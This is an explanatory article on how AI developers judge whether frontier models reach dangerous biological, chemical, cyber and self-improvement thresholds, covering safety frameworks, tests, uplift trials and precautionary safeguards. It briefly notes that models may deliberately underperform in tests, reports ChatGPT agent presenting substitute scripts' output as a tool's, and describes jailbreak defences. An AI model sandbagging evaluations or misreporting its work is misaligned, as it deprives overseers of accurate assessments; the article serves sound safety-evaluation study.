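# How AI developers decide whether a frontier model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold

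## What a capability determination is

A capability determination is an AI developer's decision that one of its models has, has not, or may have reached a level of ability the developer considers dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies describe these levels in advance, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They promise to strengthen protections for a model at one of these levels before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further.

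Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until it can write, program and, increasingly, work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Nobody programs these abilities in individually, and some of them surprise the developer. To learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer, the developer has to test it and then argue about what the results mean.

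### Frameworks, thresholds, safeguards and system cards

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and the evaluation group METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Their contents differ more than the shared label suggests. All twelve cover measures against misuse of a released model, eleven cover protecting model weights from theft, and nine contain capability thresholds. Only seven commit to elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of in a test, through prompting, tools, extra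 compute or further training.

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means that the help counts only where it goes beyond what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, a difference researchers call uplift. A model is Critical in the same category if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can take a biological threat through the whole engineering process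 without a human when connected to the right equipment.

Across the categories, OpenAI uses High for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for capabilities that create qualitatively new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It handles lesser harms through other policies.

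Companies name and define capability levels differently. Google DeepMind bases its framework on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Microsoft grades each capability as low, medium, high or critical. Comparing "critical" ratings from two developers therefore requires reading both definitions.

Safeguards are measures against misuse of the model, theft of its weights, or unauthorised action by the model itself. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (separate detectors that block dangerous questions and answers), and monitoring that can halt an automated task partway through. Encryption and restricted access protect the weights.

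The public usually learns of a determination from the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to give its tests and safety findings. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), each of the three categories has its own chapter, and the biology chapter separates the tests for High from the tests for Critical. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI logged six changes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in the four weeks after release, including a correction to health-question scores from a misconfigured test run. The card is a public account of the decision, but the company bases the decision on other documents. At OpenAI, staff compile an internal Capabilities Report for a committee of company leaders, and the public may see a redacted or summarised version.

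### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

A developer that follows a framework has to decide where to put the threshold, whether a particular model has reached it, and whether that model's safeguards are good enough. Only the second decision is a capability determination, though news reports often treat all three as one.

Developers set the threshold in advance and apply it to every model. OpenAI first asks whether a capability could plausibly lead to severe harm, whether it can be measured, whether the harm would be new compared with what existing tools allow, and whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. If so, staff write a threat model, an account of how someone could get from the model's help to the harm, and derive the thresholds from it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves the threat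 models. Setting a threshold depends heavily on judgement about how much added danger warrants a reaction, so two people who agree on everything a model can do may still disagree about where the threshold belongs.

A capability determination is meant to be a finding of fact about one model. At OpenAI, staff decide in advance which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. They then run the tests and put the results, with any doubts about them, into the Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group weighs that report along with any other evidence, so a score alone does not decide the outcome. Because the question at this stage is what the model could do for a determined attacker, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available.

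OpenAI does consider refusals when it judges its safeguards. Its staff prepare a separate Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur in the planned release, the measures that address each one, the evidence that the measures work, and the remaining risk. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or ask for better ones. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

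Some announcements look contradictory unless the capability determination is kept separate from the judgement on safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later. A Critical rating describes the model's ability, and OpenAI had separately concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Someone who objects to that release might dispute the threshold, the rating or the safeguards, and would need different evidence for each.

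Competitors' releases can also affect which safeguards a developer requires, but not its capability determination. OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this does not meaningfully raise overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's. But it measures uplift in biology against the tools available in 2021, so later releases by competitors do not change whether a model counts as High in biology.

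### The possible outcomes and what they oblige a developer to do

When a developer finds that a model has reached a threshold, it must apply the safeguards attached to that threshold. At OpenAI, a High rating generally requires security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires protection against harmful actions by the model itself when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For a High rating in self-improvement, the framework's table of duties lists only the security controls. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI commits to halting further development, whether or not it plans a release, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

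A finding that a model has not reached a threshold requires the developer to do very little. If the automated tests stay below their pre-set scores, OpenAI's committee may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The finding can become outdated because prompting methods and supporting software keep improving after the tests end, so OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of a model. Letting customers train the model further, releasing its weights, or adding significant new features can also prompt a new assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safety and security measures even before a model reaches its thresholds, as part of ordinary development.

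The remaining possibility is that the developer **cannot rule out** that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's written procedure does not list this outcome. The committee can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. Because deeper research takes months and products ship on a schedule, developers have come to make precautionary designations while still uncertain, treating the model as if it had reached the threshold and applying the same safeguards. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, conceding that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, in wording preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents.

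Anthropic (2026) explains why this happens, using the term "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is also poor evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial ended.

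A precautionary designation can disrupt a developer's work as much as a firm finding. When OpenAI first announced, in August 2026, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also began to monitor all use of the model with tools (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A significant number of workloads were still on hold eleven days later. But Anthropic, which had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rival companies to act, found that "we cannot rule it out" persuades them much less.

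Developers make these findings separately for each category and each model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together on 17 November 2026. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives both models the same ratings in cybersecurity and biology, but only Astra reaches High in self-improvement. Saying that a model "crossed the threshold" is therefore incomplete without specifying which threshold, in which category, and under whose framework.

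### From voluntary promise to legal requirement

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first in September of that year. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed a few months later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have joined since.

All of these early policies rested on "if-then" commitments, which say that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going on. This form suited a field that disagreed about how near the danger was. A company could sign up without conceding that its current models were dangerous, and a sceptic who thought no model would ever reach the threshold could accept a promise they expected never to take effect. Anthropic also hoped that the rule would force its own staff to finish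 safeguards on time and push competitors to match them. It says the policy had some success on both counts. To comply, Anthropic built classifiers against weapons-related requests, and in May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. It also says its example led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks soon afterward.

An if-then promise works only if people can tell when its condition has been met and the company can do what it promised, and both have proved difficult. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that some of the safeguards it had imagined for later levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. It cited research by RAND, a policy institute, which judged that securing model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".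 Anthropic's rewritten policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and its safety roadmap sets public goals instead of hard commitments. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework too.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had already found the promises loose. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with the highest going to an earlier version of Anthropic's framework. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify some of the most important steps, including a pause in development. Those industries set a hard standard for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which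 may not match what they do. The wording still matters for capability determinations, because outsiders have little else to hold a developer to.

Legislators have since made the voluntary documents mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The EU Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. New York, through its RAISE Act, and Illinois have also passed framework laws. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a similar compliance document. In both California and the EU, developers still define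 the thresholds, which now carry more legal weight.

### Main determinations, May 2025 to December 2026

Most entries in this table are about OpenAI's models, largely because OpenAI announces a named level in each category with its major releases. The table does not include every finding by Anthropic and Google DeepMind on their 2026 models.

| Date | Developer | Model | Domain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
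| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule out; ASL-3 activated |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High |
| Before August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | High reached, Critical not reached |
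| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra (later GPT-6 Astra) | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra (later GPT-6 Astra) | Cybersecurity | Critical reached |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Cybersecurity | Critical reached |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Biology and chemistry | High reached |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High reached |
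| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | AI self-improvement | High not reached |

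## How a threshold is turned into tests

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent browses the web and runs code for its user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it would count as High in biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Nobody can test this directly, because doing so would mean letting novices try to make a weapon. Instead, developers define who the novice is and what that person would have to do, then pick out the steps where the novice would probably fail. They test the model on harmless or partial versions of those steps and compare its scores with what people manage without it. Two teams that make these choices differently can reach different conclusions about the same model.

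### From a sentence to the steps an attacker would find hard

Designing the tests begins with a threat model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, committed staff to mapping the likely attackers, the routes open to them, the points on each route where a model's ability would matter, and the kinds of harm. Staff also had to argue convincingly that they had tested every threat model with substantial risk, which is demanding because it includes attacks they have not thought of.

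Anthropic's threshold at the time concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate threat models for two kinds of attacker. One covers individuals or small groups with limited resources, who might seek known chemical or biological weapons. The other covers moderately resourced teams, perhaps with expert backing, who might seek new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic calls the second threat model inherently uncertain.

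Even wording this specific leaves test teams with much to define. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, defined a novice in biology as someone who had passed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related subject but had not finished a degree in the field. In most of their scenarios, the attacker worked alone with $7,500. The attack had to aim at 100 or more casualties, and the plan had to cover everything from buying materials to avoiding capture. OpenAI's bar for severe harm is far higher, so a finding under Amazon's definition would not settle the question under OpenAI's. The frameworks seldom supply such numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, partly because words such as "severe"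 and "acceptable" came with no measurable condition.

Once the attacker and the goal are fixed, the team divides the route into stages. OpenAI uses five for biological threats: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Within each stage, the testers look for bottlenecks, the steps where most attempts would fail. Many experts think the main bottleneck is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and rarely write down. Anthropic found in 2025 that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some suspected that others overstated it as a barrier. Whether it is the main bottleneck affects the whole test programme, because a model with perfect written answers adds little if a novice lacks practical skill but may add a lot if the novice lacks information.

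### Ruling out and ruling in

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic divides its tests into two types. A *rule-out* test can show that a model is below a threshold. The testers choose a skill that any dangerous assistant would need, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory protocol. If the model lacks that skill, they can infer that it cannot do the full, harder task. These tests are inexpensive because a computer can put hundreds of questions to a model without any human participants. But a pass shows very little, since a model may have one necessary skill and lack all the others.

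A *rule-in* test can show that a model has reached the threshold. The model has to perform consistently on realistic tasks, and testers usually have to find out whether people do better with its help. Anthropic describes such tests as much harder to run than rule-out tests, which made up most of its tests in 2025. Other companies published less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for controlled trials with human participants at seven developers and found one only at Anthropic (*Human uplift trials*, 2025).

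Anthropic describes a model that has passed the cheap tests but not yet faced an expensive one as being in a "zone of ambiguity". It set such a zone for two long virology tasks, in which the model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. Scores under 50% ruled the capability out, scores over 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Anthropic did not conclude from the 83% score that the model had reached the threshold, because the tasks cover only part of the route to a weapon, but it said the results increased its concern.

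### Question sets, expert probing and hacking tasks

The most common test is a set of questions that human experts have also answered. For one set, OpenAI took 108 published laboratory protocols, introduced a serious error into each, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below both figures. On a different set, about tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of experts, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. Whether a model is "better than experts" can therefore depend on the set of questions and on which expert score the developer uses as the baseline.

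Baselines also go out of date. Anthropic used virology questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio in their strictest multiple-choice form, with the experts' average of 22.1% as the pass mark. Its older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed, so Anthropic called the test saturated. Marking can be unreliable too. On 33 questions about biological weapons, the pass mark was to match or beat experts on more than 80%. Opus 4 outdid the experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessors, but Anthropic put little weight on that result because human graders had scored the answers. A model with web access may also look up an answer, which raises its score without showing any ability to reason.

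In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, without a fixed set of questions, and then judge what they got. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte did this with Opus 4 over three days. They wrote a report on whether releasing the model without stricter safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk, rather than grading the model against a pass mark. They judged that it substantially raised the risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, but that it also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

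OpenAI had seven experts spend three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and that a beginner would still need practical skill and judgement. Some of its mistakes could have delayed even a semi-experienced person by months. These opinions are informative, but OpenAI's threshold is about novices, and the experts were guessing how novices would fare. Gupta and colleagues accept that red-teaming can prove that a model can produce a particular dangerous output, but they doubt that it can show whether access to the model makes a whole population of non-experts better at anything.

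In cybersecurity, the model can attempt the harmful act itself against a target the testers own, and a computer can check whether it worked. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into software or decipher something to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a harder test, called a cyber range, the model had to move from machine to machine through a simulated network, modelled on a small online retailer's, until it reached the sensitive data. None of OpenAI's models could do this alone or with hints, though several could when the testers supplied part of the attack code. Giving partial help shows testers how far a failing model is from success.

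### Trials with novices and the uplift ratio

To measure what a model adds, researchers assign people to two groups, give both the same task and let only one group use the model. The uplift ratio is the average result of the group with the model divided by the average result of the group without it:

uplift ratio = result with the model ÷ result without the model

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 3 means that the group with it did three times as well. If each attempt either succeeds or fails and the number of attempts stays the same, a ratio of 3 means three times as many successes, which is why people who worry about rare disasters prefer ratios to gaps. But a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give a ratio of 3, so a ratio means little without the control group's result. The ratio falls below 1 if the group with the model does worse. *Principles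 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through outside contractors, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and the other groups also had either Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% (±13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (±11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (±13), which made the uplift ratio 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made what Anthropic calls critical failures.

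Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The Opus 4 result was on the acceptable side, but close enough to 2.8 that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. With the control group at 25%, no model could have scored in the range that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Even a perfect score of 100% in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, presumably means a gain of 80 percentage points, and the largest possible gain was 75.

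Anthropic also acknowledged that trials on paper are much weaker stand-ins for reality, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory test instead, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and received goals but no instructions. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with safety classifiers off. The other half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked.

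Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. The models seemed to help along the way. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and more of them succeeded at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But they struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

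Written tests may well exaggerate the danger, but comparing Anthropic's 2.53 with Hong and colleagues' 0.79 does not show this, because Anthropic averaged marks for a plan while Hong and colleagues counted finished experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. The baselines also differ. Anthropic measured danger against the tools of 2023, OpenAI uses those of 2021, and trial participants searched the internet as it was at the time.

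### What a small trial can settle

In a hypothetical trial, 20 people attempt a task with a model and 20 without it. Eight succeed with the model and five without it, so the success rates are 40% and 25%. The gap is 15 percentage points and the uplift ratio is 1.6.

To see how far chance could have moved that gap, take each group's success rate *p*, multiply it by 1 − *p*, divide by the number of people, add the two results and take the square root:

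√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.146

The standard error is 14.6 points, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, runs from about −14 to +44 points. The data are also compatible with a ratio of success rates anywhere from about 0.6 to 4. The model might have made people somewhat worse at the task, or it might have quadrupled their success rate, so the trial doesn't establish either "no uplift" or "large uplift". Halving the interval's width takes four times as many participants, because the width shrinks with the square root of their number. If the true success rates were 25% and 40%, a trial would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

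Anthropic's groups were about half the size of these invented ones, though a graded score gives more information than a pass or fail. The precision of its result depends on what the ±13 stands for. If it is the spread between participants, a rough 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the uncertainty of each average, the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.6. Both intervals include Anthropic's line of 2.8.

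Even a large trial can be inconclusive. Hong and colleagues planned theirs assuming that about 19% of people would finish the core tasks without AI models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Afterwards the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit for novices using the models of mid-2025 is therefore likely but unproven, and a very large one is improbable.

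A developer's conclusion from such an interval depends on where it has placed the burden of proof. A developer that counts a model as dangerous only when a trial shows a statistically significant uplift will tend to clear models tested in small trials. If it instead counts a model as safe only when the trial excludes a worrying ratio, it won't be able to rule the threshold out with the same small trials.

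Gupta and colleagues tested 527 participants across four kinds of weapon and counted an uplift as material only if it met three criteria. The difference had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, amount to at least a tenth of the scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan with the model from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing one. Only the radiological plans met all three. Yet for every kind of weapon, experts rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's in some of the model-assisted plans, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. The team then trained the model against the radiological weakness, retested it and found it below their criteria.

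*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for the opposite emphasis because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends lenient corrections for multiple comparisons and trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example a ratio of 5. Such trials are less expensive than they sound because large effects take fewer participants to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% with that reliability takes roughly 80 people in each group. The strict rule better protects against announcing a danger that isn't there, but the argument for the cautious rule seems stronger when the decision concerns catastrophic harm.

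OpenAI estimates the uncertainty of its automated test scores by resampling a model's repeated attempts at the same problems. It warns that this can make the confidence intervals too narrow for small test sets, because it does not capture how much the score would change with different problems.

### Elicitation

These results also depend on elicitation, meaning how well the testers or participants used the model. A badly worded prompt, a refusal, a missing tool or a run that stops too early will make a model look weaker than it is. Few mistakes make a model look stronger, and the main one is testing it on questions whose answers it has already seen. Weak elicitation therefore biases results towards finding that the threshold has not been reached. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) aims for a score that reflects the abilities people could plausibly draw out with further work, because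 an attacker may retrain or modify a model that the developer tested as it was.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic told testers to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards, and to consider what an attacker with realistic resources could add, including expert prompting, supporting software and further training. In practice, its staff used versions with the refusal training removed, let them reason at length, gave them search and biology tools, and rewrote prompts after studying the failures. These methods don't always bring out a model's full ability. On one virology task, the finished Claude 4 models scored higher than the versions with refusal training removed.

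Testers must also decide how to score repeated attempts. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised the score to 81%. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. A hacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so OpenAI gave its models credit for a hacking challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

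The amount of computing a model may use has become a larger problem. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens per task, and some took up to 50 million. Earlier models had mostly stopped improving at much smaller budgets. AISI reports that since November 2025 the newest models have productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in cyber tests. Readers often cannot check how large the budget was. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) surveyed 61 published test set-ups, 42 of which gave no token limit.

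In trials with people, the participants have to draw out a model's abilities themselves, and they may do it badly. In Hong and colleagues' study, 40 per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Such a trial may underestimate what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker has longer to learn than eight weeks of four-hour sessions and people are getting more practised with these tools every year, though one could argue that a threshold about novices should measure how well novices use the models. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

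Testing will miss some of what a model can do however hard the testers try, and a model may underperform on purpose. METR has suggested adding a safety margin for ability that later work could unlock, and Anthropic's 2025 policy asked staff for informal forecasts of how much scores would rise before the next full assessment. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish each result as a lower bound, with the conditions under which they obtained it. It also argues that developers must do elicitation testing before release if they will have no control over the model afterwards, as when anyone can download its weights.

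## Designations made because a threshold could not be ruled out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it said in the announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Anthropic's trial of novices writing weapons plans had produced a result just short of the threshold it had set in advance, and the model's result on one of the two long virology tasks fell in the range that called for more evaluation. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a longer account released with the model, explains that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

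### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

Anthropic had made part of the decision before it had any results for the new model. It had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be sufficiently far below the threshold for help with weapons. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the relevant tests, and the company expected a successor to come close to the threshold. It decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet established that the model needed those safeguards. The company wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them.

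The test results then gave a stronger reason for the designation. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some of the outside specialists who tested it said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any other model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, improved much less and stayed under the older ASL-2 safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", referring to someone synthesising something like COVID. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the remark.

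Anthropic presented its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 as voluntary caution. Its policy lets it deploy a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs, but requires the higher standard for any model it has not determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic had made that determination for Sonnet 3.7 but not for Opus 4. On a plain reading, the policy required ASL-3 once the tests came back unclear, and "precautionary" described the state of the evidence more than a choice.

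The policy also obliged Anthropic to check that a model released under ASL-3 did not need ASL-4, the next level up, and the company said it had ruled that out. Anthropic kept the right to remove or adjust the safeguards if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 had not surpassed the threshold. As worded, that condition is easier to meet than the one for avoiding ASL-3 at release, which required the model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. A model slightly short of the threshold would need ASL-3 at release, but the company could drop ASL-3 once it had shown that the model was short.

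ASL-3 covers both misuse of the released model and theft of its weights. To guard against misuse, Anthropic had to make its systems "robust to persistent attempts" to exploit the dangerous capability. The biosecurity experts it consulted thought a model would help a weapon-maker mainly through long projects with many exchanges, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks rather than trying to stop every isolated fact from getting out. Universal jailbreaks are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections.

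The main new defence was a set of language-model classifiers that block a narrow range of material in real time. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and acceptable requests. It also ran slower checks afterwards, paid outside researchers to find jailbreaks, and aimed to fix new ones within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also applied to chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

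Anthropic put in place more than 100 controls against theft. A second person had to approve each employee's request for access to the weights, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because model weights are very large, this limit makes stealing them take longer and gives the company more time to notice. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the standard anticipated.

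### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI reached a similar position eight weeks later, when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, though it conceded that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High. It rated the model below High in cybersecurity and saw no improvement in the abilities relevant to AI self-improvement, so it was not routinely assigning High ratings.

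The biology results were mixed. ChatGPT agent fell short of the experts' consensus on both laboratory question sets described earlier. On 350 unpublished virology questions, it scored no higher than OpenAI's previous models, though every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. Experts from Signature Science, a national security research firm, tried to design new biological threats with ChatGPT agent and found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

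SecureBio's testers found more to worry about. They judged the agent roughly as capable as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but better at tasks that rewarded finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. It partly succeeded at a simulated task that required getting around a well-established control to obtain a pathogen. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with it noticed that it could handle a chain of linked requests in a single exchange.

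Some of SecureBio's scores were probably too low. During testing, the agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long series of searches, and its results on two sets of questions fell below o3's. In another test, it failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's. This was a failure of ability, but a user who could not spot the substitution might lose weeks because of it.

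None of this work was a controlled trial with novices, so OpenAI based its judgement about novices on experts' estimates and on tests of knowledge that a novice might not be able to use.

OpenAI argued that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High and that several small gains could together move a model past the threshold, so it did not base the designation on any single result. This reasoning prevents a developer from comparing each new model only with the last one, calling every difference minor, and ending up after five releases with a model far more dangerous than the first. However, once a company believes it is on the cusp, almost any improvement will justify a designation, and the particular model's test results matter much less.

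In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. It did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026.

### How small a probability is enough

Both companies acted on a suspicion they could not confirm. A short calculation shows when that is reasonable. Let *p* be the developer's estimated probability that the model is dangerous. Let *C* be the loss from putting safeguards on a model that does not need them, and *H* the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected.

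A developer that designates the model wastes *C* if the model is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. A developer that doesn't designate suffers *H* if the model is dangerous, so its expected loss is *p* × *H*. Designating is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is fifty times *C*, the developer should designate the model once the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The cutoff is about 9% if *H* is ten times *C* and 0.1% if *H* is a thousand times *C*.

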